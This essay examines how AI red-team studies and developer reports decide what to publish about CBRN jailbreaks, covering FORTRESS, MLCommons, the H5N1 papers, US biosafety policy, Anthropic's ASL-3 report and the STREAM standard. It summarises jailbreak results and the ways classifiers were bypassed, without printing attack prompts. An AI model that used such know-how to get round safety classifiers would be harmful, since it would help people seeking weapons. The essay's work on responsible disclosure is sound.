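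Publishing the prompts lets other researchers repeat the test and judge whether the questions were fair, but it also lets attackers paste them into a model. A prompt written by a specialist may be hazardous even without its jailbreak wording, because it shows which question the specialist thought worth asking. A scoring rubric poses a similar risk because it lists what a complete answer would contain.

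The model's replies are the strongest evidence that the failure was serious, but only specialists can assess them, and the few readers who could use them include the people the safeguard was meant to stop. Redacting the replies helps only a little, because a tester who isn't a specialist may remove what looks alarming and miss details that would help an attacker. A short expert assessment gives readers most of what they need.

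### FORTRESS and full release

Knight and colleagues published all 500 adversarial prompts in the public set of FORTRESS, along with their rubrics and harmless counterparts. They also published each model's scores by hazard and type of attack. They acknowledged that the material might help people misuse models, but believed it was "essential to disclose this research in its entirety" so that others could strengthen safeguards. Before the release, they gave their findings and data to the companies whose models they had tested. They kept a private set only to stop developers from training on it, and they plan to release it later.

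Publishing FORTRESS made later research easier, as intended. Later in 2025, Kumar, Birur and colleagues ran 180 of its prompts on ten commercial models for *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*.

The harm from publishing the prompts is harder to see. Some of the models that answered them in 2025 have open weights, so anyone who kept a copy can still use the same prompts on it. The prompts contain no classified information, and their writers were not weapons specialists, so the harm is probably small. Still, Knight and colleagues could have published the 320 prompts on terrorism, fraud and other crimes, and given the 180 CBRNE prompts only to researchers who identified themselves. Kumar and colleagues could then have requested the CBRNE prompts.

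### MLCommons and controlled release

Maple and colleagues made almost the opposite choice in 2026. Their criteria for releasing material about a weakness are its severity, its possible consequences, and whether it transfers to other systems, can be exploited at scale, and can be patched. For each hazard, they also considered whether the harm is reversible, whether the content has a lawful use, how sophisticated the likely attackers are, and whether those attackers lack information or physical materials.

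The distinction between having a weapon's materials and having the instructions helps in deciding whether to publish a single reply. Someone who has the materials for a weapon but not the instructions would gain a great deal from a leaked transcript, while someone with neither would gain less. Maple and colleagues looked especially closely at indiscriminate weapons because the worst outcomes are catastrophic, hard to contain and dependent on specialised knowledge.

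They published an overall grade and Resilience Gap for each of the eight systems, but reported results for each hazard and attack category only as averages across the systems. They withheld the names of specific attacks, the attack prompts, the code and the configuration of the automated judge. They published the judge's error rates and scoring rules, but not its component models, because a developer could otherwise tune a system to score well with the judge.

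They also withheld every score for a single system on a single hazard, partly because one consortium member argued that results this sensitive should appear only with margins of error. Version 1.0 could not meet that condition. The judge made more mistakes than the team's target allowed, and it returned only a yes or a no, so any margin of error would have covered sampling error but not the judge's own mistakes. Each hazard also had only 24 seed prompts.

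Maple and colleagues plan to publish scores for single systems once they can attach proper margins of error, but even then they expect to keep the weapons results pooled. Waiting for proper margins is a good condition, because a false score could damage a company that had done nothing wrong or reassure people about one that had.

By contrast, the team expects to publish each system's scores on child sexual exploitation. The subject received equal scrutiny, but child-safety experts advised that the scores would help the organisations that respond to abuse. It is hard to think of a comparable group that needs public weapons scores for each model. A hospital choosing a chatbot has little use for its nerve-agent score, and a government institute can ask for that score privately.

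MLCommons keeps the complete record, including prompts, replies and human labels, and offers authorised auditors and researchers access under controlled conditions. So far, one member organisation has reviewed how the team implemented the attacks. This is a limited audit because members can have a stake in the results. Google, for example, supplied two of the eight systems, and one of the paper's many authors works at Google DeepMind. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but a review by someone with no stake in them would be more convincing. Outsiders can review secret material. SecureBio has reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of an Anthropic risk report, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*.

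### Choices between the two

Most red-team papers fall between these examples. Kumar and colleagues withheld their own 200 prompts and the code that disguised them, and told the affected developers before publishing. But they named their types of attack and printed each model's failure rate for each, so a reader can see which model was easiest to attack and roughly how. They suggest that describing the method openly keeps the work reproducible. This is only partly true, because anyone can use the 180 prompts from FORTRESS, but nobody else can repeat the test on the 200 withheld ones.

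*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards hold up over long conversations, withholds the exact attack prompts and the descriptions of two test objectives. Verified safety researchers can request summaries of the objectives, and researchers who want to replicate the work can request the full material. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025), which concerns customer-service chatbots, offers details of its attack to trusted parties that the attack may affect.

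*Blind Compliance* (2026) reprints an existing jailbreak to analyse its language. According to the paper, the argument could not be made without the text, and the jailbreak's creator had already taken public credit for it. The same year, a researcher posted a limited account of a universal jailbreak on a forum but withheld the prompt, out of concern that a malicious actor might reconstruct the attack.

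| Study | What it published | What it withheld | Told developers first? | Who can see the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS, by Knight and colleagues | 500 prompts, rubrics, scores by model and hazard | A private test set, for later release | Yes | Nobody yet |
| MLCommons v1.0, by Maple and colleagues | Overall result for each system; pooled results by hazard and attack category | Attacks, prompts, code, scores by system and hazard | Gave notice under its benchmarking policy | Authorised auditors and researchers |
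| Kumar and colleagues | Types of attack, rates for each model | 200 prompts and code | Yes | No route stated |
| *ADVERSA* | General strategies | Exact prompts, two objectives | No | Researchers, on request |
| *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* | Findings and general strategies | Details of the attack | Not stated | Trusted parties it may affect, on request |
| *Blind Compliance* | An existing jailbreak, in full | Nothing stated | Not stated | Not applicable |

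Offering material "on request" takes researchers little effort, but it works only if someone checks who is asking. A single author would have difficulty verifying a stranger's identity by email, and may change jobs before the request arrives. A university office or a government institute would be better suited to handling requests for CBRNE material.

Few teams check whether withholding details from a paper has worked. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) is an exception. Its team watched experienced engineers try to rebuild the attack from the public paper and confirmed that they still had substantial work to do. The team also gave companies at least six weeks' notice.

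### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Biologists faced this problem before AI researchers did. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a version of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. Flu researchers then paused this type of experiment. The pause was planned to last 60 days but lasted about a year.

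Redaction was hard to carry out because public-health laboratories that track bird flu had good reason to want the missing details, and no system existed for deciding who qualified and sending the details only to them. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The US board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its advice. It supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's main findings by 12 votes to 6. The papers appeared in May and June.

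The Dutch government also required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and got one. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court declined to rule on it in 2015.

The board reversed itself partly because the details could help people watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, so this history does not prove that redaction fails. A chatbot's instructions for a weapon have no such defensive use. A developer needs the jailbreak to repair its model, and can use it to produce the reply. The case is therefore a poor precedent for publishing replies, but it supports setting up controlled access before anyone needs it.

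The board also gave its advice late, after both groups had finished their experiments, reviewers had read the manuscripts, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. If a red team waits until it has written its paper to decide what to withhold, several people may already have copies of the draft.

### What US policy became

The US government published its first policy on dual-use research of concern in March 2012, while the board was reconsidering the two papers. It issued further policies in 2014, 2017 and 2024. The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026) replaced them all on 20 July 2026.

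The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. If a project might meet that definition, the scientists must assess its risks and benefits before an independent national body reviews it. Unlike the older policies, which relied on lists of agents, this one is based on risk. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, reads the policy as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Under that reading, the government would refuse to fund such experiments, rather than wait to redact the resulting papers.

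Critics think the policy goes too far. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that some infectious-disease and biosafety experts fear the policy could weaken preparation for future outbreaks.

The policy is much milder on publication. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for potentially dangerous work, and editors "could consider" stricter review than usual. Scientists can still face binding limits through their funding, because a project's risk management plan may require them to warn a journal before submitting a paper. An institution that breaks the policy's reporting and oversight rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

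The policy was not yet fully in operation in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main US funder of medical research, keeps flagged projects paused until the agency sets its own requirements. The policy gave funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance, and research institutions 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to set up review committees. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, noted in November that stopping privately funded work would require further legislation.

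The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, such as a study that only tests a chatbot, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. The ban would apply if the researchers then planned to make or modify a biological agent that the chatbot had described. The policy also requires scientists to consider information hazards as a harm to society, so a university's new committee might reasonably ask to see a paper based on biological transcripts. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology, and the group's advice could change the rule. The policy covers only biological agents and toxins, so it does not apply to purely chemical findings.

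### A warning without the data

The closest precedent for a chatbot study is a 2022 chemistry paper, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins. Urbina and Ekins worked for a small company whose software designs possible medicines. For a Swiss conference on new technology and weapons, they used the software to search for toxic molecules. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons.

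The paper reported the experiment, the time it took and the number of molecules, but withheld the molecules themselves. This was sensible because policymakers and other chemists needed to know how quickly ordinary research software could be misused, and they could understand that without the list.

The warning still carried an idea hazard, since it told readers what such software might do. Urbina and his co-authors accepted that risk because they thought people in their field, themselves included, had hardly considered misuse. Withholding the list also prevented outsiders from checking how many of the predictions were plausible. Kumar and colleagues cite the experiment as a sign that the risks are "not only theoretical", which is a little strong because nobody made or tested any of the molecules. People can exaggerate a withheld result when they repeat it, so a tester who withholds data should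 be especially plain about what the study did not establish.

### "It is already online"

*Blind Compliance* relies on this argument, which holds up fairly well for the jailbreak it reprints. The jailbreak's creator had published the text, it was circulating freely, and developers had had ample opportunity to read it. But *Blind Compliance* also raises the concern that its analysis, which connects jailbreaks to research on coercion between people, might make such attacks more effective. The jailbreak's earlier availability doesn't address that concern, because the connection to coercion research was new.

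*ADVERSA*'s author told no developer before publishing because the strategies were already well known. Yet the paper withholds the exact prompts because they could help attackers. If the prompts are useful enough to withhold from the public, they are probably worth sending to the companies whose models they defeated. Developers can also learn from hearing that a known strategy still works.

The argument that a reply is already online is weakest for weapons text, since Judge Warren's point about combining public facts applies here too. A tester who relies on the argument should be able to point to one public source that contains the same information in about the same form. A reply that can be matched only by combining five sources doesn't count as already online. Searching for those sources may itself produce a dangerous collection, so with CBRNE material it is usually better to drop the argument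 than to try to prove it.

### "A patch removes the risk"

Once a developer has blocked a method, some details become safer to publish. The date of the fix and the failure rate of the old version are of little use to an attacker. The method itself could still be useful, because variants of it may work.

All eight systems in the MLCommons benchmark have open weights, and Maple and colleagues treat weaknesses that nobody can patch centrally as a reason for greater caution. Before publishing a method, a tester should try it and some close variants on the repaired model and on the other major models, including open ones. Many testers will not be able to do this, because it takes work and may break the other companies' rules, and those who cannot do it have no good basis for claiming that the risk has gone.

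A developer can also improve a model's score without fixing the underlying problem, by training on the published prompts. Maple and colleagues cite research that found most public benchmarks stop being useful almost immediately. A later score on FORTRESS's public prompts is therefore weak evidence that a patch worked, and a score on the private set would be better evidence.

### "Secrecy protects the company"

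This complaint is often correct, because printing only an average benefits developers with weak safeguards and leaves customers unable to tell whether they are using the worst model or the best. The MLCommons policy also lets providers decline publication under certain conditions. Providers of open-weight systems could decline only if their licence or terms prohibited benchmarking, which none did, but this may matter more when the benchmark covers closed models.

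A tester can address much of the complaint by separating details that would help an attacker from those that would only embarrass a company, such as the dates of the report and the reply, the time taken to fix the flaw, and the number of later failures. None of these embarrassing details helps anyone make a weapon, so the tester can publish them all while withholding every prompt, unless an NDA forbids it.

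*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* raises a related objection from computer security. It argues that "security through obscurity", which means relying on attackers not to know how a system works, leaves defenders unprepared, but it redacts the details of its own attack. The two positions are compatible. A developer shouldn't depend on secrecy to protect its model, but researchers can say publicly that the model is weak and still withhold the prompt while the developer builds a better defence. The objection has even less force for a model's replies, because publishing a recipe for a weapon doesn't teach anyone how to build a better safeguard.

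### Conference and journal rules

Computer-science conferences mostly let authors decide what to release and ask them to explain their decisions. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, asks in its 2025 checklist whether a paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The checklist guidelines allow authors to withhold code, and reviewers may not reject a paper for that alone unless the code is central to the contribution. The guidelines' example of such a contribution is a new benchmark, so a CBRNE benchmark is under the most pressure to release the most sensitive material.

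Security conferences have more experience with flaws in working systems. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has told authors that notifying the affected companies 45 to 90 days before publication is consistent with their ethical duties. The six weeks in the boundary-point paper is three days short of that range, though the paper gives it as a minimum. USENIX Security expects authors to share their data and code by default and to justify anything they hold back.

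JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreak tests, requires people who submit an attack to release it openly, according to Maple and colleagues. A team with a CBRNE jailbreak should therefore avoid JailbreakBench, but it could comply with the rules of SORRY-Bench, which controls access to its dataset.

Journals in the life sciences have a stronger tradition of refusing material. In a 2003 joint statement, a group of editors and scientists agreed that if a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefits, the journal should have the authors modify it or not publish it. The 2026 US policy builds on this practice. If a journal asks authors to address such research in their cover letter, they must describe their precautions, any limits their funder placed on information, and the status of their institution's review.

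These rules do little about preprints, the unreviewed papers that researchers post online. Red-team studies often appear as preprints first, sometimes months before a conference committee reads them, so the committee can improve only later versions. Authors who want outside advice have to seek it before posting. Sharing the withheld text with a reviewer abroad may count as an export, and an anonymous reviewer is hard to vet. A journal could instead ask one specialist, whose identity it knows, to inspect the material at the authors' university and confirm the main claims.

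### A decision on an invented study

Suppose the university team with the toxic-chemical transcript has finished a larger study. It sent 20 requests about toxic chemicals to each of four chatbots, first as plain questions and then with the jailbreak. The chatbots gave harmful replies to two of the 80 plain requests and 24 of the 80 with the jailbreak.

| Chatbot | Harmful replies under attack | Rate and 95% interval | Repair |
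|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 20 | 5% (0.1% to 25%) | Fixed in three weeks |
| B | 6 of 20 | 30% (12% to 54%) | Fixed in six weeks |
| C | 8 of 20 | 40% (19% to 64%) | No answer after 90 days |
| D, with open weights | 9 of 20 | 45% (23% to 68%) | Downloaded copies can't be fixed |

A chemist at the university has read the two pages that first worried the team. She says they are about a weapon and are partly accurate, but she has not marked which parts are accurate.

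The team reports the failure and the pooled rates, 2.5% for plain requests and 30% under attack. It warns that the 80 disguised requests covered only 20 different questions.

The paper lists the four chatbots and gives the range, 5% to 45%, but does not print the table. The intervals for B, C and D overlap too much for the team to rank them, and a table with names would show an attacker which two models are still open to the method. Each developer receives its own results, and CAISI receives all of them.

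The hardest decision is how to handle C's failure to respond. Naming the company would put pressure on it and warn its users, but would also confirm that its model is still vulnerable. The team asks CAISI to contact C and allows another 30 days. If C still hasn't answered, the paper will name it and give the dates of the team's messages. Another team might reasonably wait longer, but the method is secret, attackers can already find weak models in public rankings, and a company that gains by ignoring reports will probably ignore the next one too.

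The paper describes the method only by one broad label from a published taxonomy. Before posting the draft, the team asks a colleague who hasn't seen the prompts to spend two days trying to rebuild the jailbreak from the draft, using the school's old exam answers as the target. If the colleague succeeds, the team cuts more detail. The team sets no date for releasing the full method, because copies of D will remain in use for years.

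The team publishes the harmless comparison questions and the chatbots' refusal rate. It withholds the 20 dangerous requests, the jailbreak wording, and all of the replies, even in redacted form. The paper reports that a chemist judged at least one reply relevant to a weapon, but it omits the chemical's name and her view of the reply's accuracy because both would make a leaked transcript more useful.

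The team stores the withheld files in an encrypted archive at the university and prints a hash of the archive in the paper. The hash is a short code computed from the files, and it would change if anyone altered them, so an auditor can later confirm that the evidence has not changed since publication. An appendix lists everything the team withheld, the reason for each item, who has already seen it, and which university office decides on requests for access.

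## Judging a developer's report when details are withheld

The university team's paper ends with a list of everything the team withheld. When developers report on their own models, they also leave out details that might help someone build a weapon. A reader who can't see the prompts, the replies or the full threat model still has to decide whether to believe the developer's conclusion that its CBRN safeguards are adequate.

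Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* is a good case to practise on because it is detailed and openly redacted. Anthropic published it in May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was the set of stronger protections that Anthropic's policy then required for models that had crossed its CBRN threshold, or might have. Anthropic has since replaced the models, so the report's figures do not describe Claude's current safeguards.

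### What Anthropic claimed

The policy called for safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. Anthropic took this to mean finding the most likely ways AI could help someone obtain and use a CBRN weapon, and putting significant obstacles in the way. It considered stricter readings, such as blocking every possible path, but rejected them as disproportionate. The claim that the safeguards are "adequate" is therefore narrower than it sounds, and Anthropic set no figure for "significant".

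Anthropic assumed that a non-expert would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, and would therefore need a universal jailbreak that keeps the answers accurate and detailed. It acknowledged that someone might instead get a good plan in a short exchange and carry it out without the model, but it left this possibility out of its main analysis and said its protection against it was weaker. If short exchanges are enough, a jailbreak that works only briefly could lead to serious harm.

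The main protection was a set of classifiers that checked requests and replies in real time. More powerful classifiers looked for jailbreaks afterwards. Anthropic also ran a bug bounty, hired firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and prepared ways to retrain the classifiers quickly. It let some vetted customers use the model without the classifiers.

### How good was the evidence?

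The table lists the main tests in the report.

| Test | Subject | System tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public challenge | Chemical weapons | Older classifiers | Four people answered all eight questions |
| Known jailbreaks applied to 25 questions | Biology | Release candidate | 99.7% blocked |
| Attacks saved from earlier bounty testing | Not stated | Release candidate | 98.3% blocked |
| New red-teaming, including the bounty | Not stated | Pre-release classifiers | "Several" jailbreak methods; no hours or success rate |
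| Planning trial with one jailbreak | Biology | A safeguarded model | No significant gain over the internet alone |

The fourth row should have been the most informative, because it covers people looking for new attacks on something close to the released system, but it has the least detail. The report has no results for radiological or nuclear weapons, although the threshold covered both.

According to Anthropic, 339 people in its public challenge got past the classifiers on the first question, and four of them completed all eight. HackerOne gives 339 as the total number of participants, so it isn't clear how many failed at the first question. Anthropic estimates that the four winners each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. That average leaves out everyone who gave up, so it doesn't show how long a typical attacker would need. It also measures the effort of finding a jailbreak,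 much of which an attacker can skip by copying a published one.

Two details support Anthropic. Testers who had already answered seven questions still needed at least three hours for the eighth. They also got feedback from an automated grader, which a real attacker would not have.

The challenge provides weaker evidence about the released system. Anthropic notes that it deployed smaller classifiers and designed them to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to beat.

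Anthropic argues that even a successful jailbreak makes a model less useful. It counted the expected details in each successful reply and compared the counts with those for a "helpful-only" model, a version without safeguards. Over the eight questions, the jailbroken replies averaged 4.8 points and the helpful-only replies averaged 7.0.

Anthropic describes the helpful-only model's scores as consistently much higher than the jailbreaks', but on the second question the jailbreaks scored 4.8 and the helpful-only model 4.4. On six of the eight questions, the jailbreaks' average was no more than 0.2 points above the pass mark. This suggests that testers moved on as soon as they passed, as Anthropic also suggests. The gap between the two sets of scores is therefore weak evidence about what a patient attacker could get.

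The planning trial is better evidence. Twenty-four people with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology spent up to 16 hours planning how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had the helpful-only model, and eight had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The helpful-only group did significantly better than the other two, which did about equally well.

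Anthropic had given the third group a working jailbreak, so the result could easily have gone against the company. But groups of eight are too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The trial also lasted two or three days, while the threat model concerns weeks or months. Anthropic also warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would degrade the answers as much.

The 99.7% figure from the automated tests comes from about 10,000 variations on only 25 questions, so it has the same weakness as the repeated prompts in the MLCommons benchmark. It also covers only jailbreaks that Anthropic already knew about.

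A lower block rate is not always worse. Anthropic's classifiers blocked 64.6% of a public set of questions related to weapons of mass destruction and 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic did not aim for 100% because the designers of both tests had left out the most hazardous questions. The classifiers blocked everything on Anthropic's own planning task, which was closer to the threat.

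In one experiment, Anthropic retrained its classifiers on variations of earlier attacks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took less than an hour. In one set of harmless biology questions, the retrained classifiers wrongly blocked 21.5%, up from 17.9%. Anthropic expects some new kinds of attack to get around this defence completely.

Anthropic concluded that a highly effective universal jailbreak would generally be public on at most 10% to 20% of days. That could still mean 36 to 73 days a year. The report gives no calculation to support the estimate.

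### Telling a safety redaction from a reputational one

A safety redaction removes something that would help an attacker, while a reputational one removes something that would embarrass the developer. They can look identical on the page, but a reader can ask four questions:

- Does the developer declare that something is missing?
- Does it give a reason for that particular omission?
- Has a named outsider seen the full record and reported on it?
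- Could the claim have failed, and did the developer decide beforehand what failure would look like?

A developer may report that its model passed a CBRNE test but withhold the questions for security reasons. Readers can't demand those questions, but they can ask whether an outside body saw the test and what score would have made the developer withdraw the model.

Anthropic says at the start of its report that it removed company secrets, information that could help threat actors, and preliminary analyses it was still refining. Only the second of these is clearly a safety matter, and Anthropic doesn't say in the notice which reason applies to which gap.

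| Missing from the public report | Declared? | Specific reason? | Outside statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of the threat model | Yes | No | None, though SecureBio and Deloitte advised on it |
| How the safeguards work on partners' platforms | Yes | Confidentiality | None |
| Number of jailbreaks found before release, and hours spent | No | No | None, though outside partners did some testing |
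| Calculation behind "one day in five to ten" | No | No | None |

The threat model appears to have been withheld for safety, since a full account of how an amateur might succeed would be dangerous. Safety doesn't seem to explain the missing count of jailbreaks. Testing figures such as that count or the hours testers spent wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, and Anthropic published figures of this kind for the older classifiers. It may have left the newer figure out through haste, so the omission isn't evidence of dishonesty, but the pre-release testing deserves little weight without it.

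The report does poorly on the fourth question. Four people beat all eight levels of the challenge, and Anthropic still judged the obstacles significant. It doesn't say whether 14 or 40 would have changed that judgment. Its policy required it to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within an acceptable range of risk. Anthropic listed things to monitor, such as public jailbreaks and stolen login credentials, but gave no figures for most of them.

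The one-day-in-five estimate comes closest to a testable prediction, but outsiders would have trouble testing it because they would have to find the public jailbreaks and judge the quality of the weapons answers.

### What STREAM asks for

In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues set out a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 items in six groups.

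| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 items) | The capability and threat that the test concerns; which scores would show that the model has or lacks the capability; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; who wrote and checked the answer key. For human graders: who they were, how they worked, how far they agreed. For an automated grader: which model, what instructions, whether anyone checked it against other graders |
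| Drawing out the model's ability (3) | The exact version; the active safeguards and any attempts to get past them; the prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Results (3) | Average or best scores; the margin of error and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Comparison (5) | For a human comparison: who took part, their scores, their time and tools. Without one: the reason, and another way to interpret the score |
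| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and its evidence; what would have overturned it; likely changes in the near future; how long staff had to study the results before release; any disagreements |

The standard includes an item for the scores that would settle the matter, which guards against a developer explaining away a bad result. In one of the standard's invented examples, a developer and an outside body agree beforehand that a score below 60% on a fairly easy test will count as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level laboratory skill. A score of 60% or more only means that more testing is needed. Similarly, a chatbot that fails easy algebra can't get a pupil through the mathematics exam, but passing easy algebra doesn't show that it can.

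The items on versions and safeguards help readers interpret a low score, which may mean that the model can't produce the answer or that it can but refused. A jailbreak could still extract the answer from a model that refused, so readers need to know which version the developer tested.

McCaslin and colleagues let a developer leave out hazardous details and still get credit for the item if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. For a sample question, the developer can black out the dangerous parts and leave enough for a reader to see how hard the question is.

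This rule depends on the quality of the outside statement. A useful statement would name the reviewer and describe what they saw, how long they had, who paid them, and where they disagreed with the developer. Anthropic's own summary of CAISI's opinion of the Fable 5 safeguards falls well short of that. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra comes closer, because SecureBio published its own findings.

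Each item earns one point, half a point or nothing. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every item. The score measures reporting rather than safety, so a developer could earn full marks for describing a badly designed test, and a low score doesn't mean the model is unsafe. The standard also doesn't fully cover red-teaming or trials with volunteers, which supplied most of the evidence in the ASL-3 report.

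### Three system cards from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three had helped write the standard, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them.

| | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
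|---|---|---|---|
| Items at least partly satisfied | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another | At most 11 of 23 for any test | At most 5 of 19 for any test |
| Virology test: human expert score | Included | Included | Omitted |
| Virology test: labelled margin of error | Omitted | Omitted | Included |

These reports were among the most detailed of their time, and some other companies had published none for their leading models. The reports predate STREAM, so their scores can't be used to rank the companies' current reports.

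Details missing from a developer's report could change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the other three. The virology comparison needs caution because the experts took a harder version of that test.

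OpenAI used the easier version of the same virology test, in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so o3 appeared no better. On the harder version, where the model must find every correct answer, SecureBio later measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report, so OpenAI can't be blamed for not following it, but the case shows why a system card should state the answer format.

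Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but included no example, so a reader couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or only the recall of facts. One partly blacked-out question would have helped.

No report satisfied the items on sample questions, full details of how testers drew out the model's best performance, or what evidence would have overturned the conclusion. Developers can fairly keep some questions secret, but they can usually say what result would have changed their conclusion without helping an attacker.

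### What the law requires

California's SB 53 lets developers redact their transparency documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A system card can serve as the required transparency report. A developer that redacts material must describe the nature of the redaction and justify it, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

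New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes the same duties. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

These laws make the first two of the four questions partly compulsory, but they have a large gap. They require summaries, and a developer that leaves an awkward result out of its summary has nothing to redact. They also accept trade secrets as a reason for redaction, so a lawful redaction may protect only the company's business.

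New York forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original limits were ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose 0.2% of it to a $1 million penalty.

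Large developers must also describe how they use outside evaluators, but the RAISE Act's transparency section doesn't require an independent audit. Its redaction clause doesn't require them to send the full text to the state either. All twelve developer policies that METR compared mentioned some form of accountability, but a stated intention to seek oversight doesn't provide readers with an outsider's assessment.

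A developer that signs the EU Code of Practice gives its full model report to the European Commission's AI Office by the time it releases the model in the EU. The public may get only a summary, without details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Officials can therefore check claims that other readers have to take on trust, but those readers don't automatically learn what the officials concluded.

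Large developers will also send New York confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from using their own models internally. The state's new AI office will take reports of "critical safety incidents" from developers and the public. A jailbreak that produces weapons text but harms nobody would generally not count as one, so a tester can't rely on these reports to get a developer's claims checked.

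The RAISE Act requires each transparency report to include a way to contact the developer. The university team could use that contact to ask which version of the classifiers the red-teamers attacked, how many hours they spent, and what result would have delayed the release. That provision doesn't require the developer to answer, but it could answer all three questions without revealing anything about a weapon.
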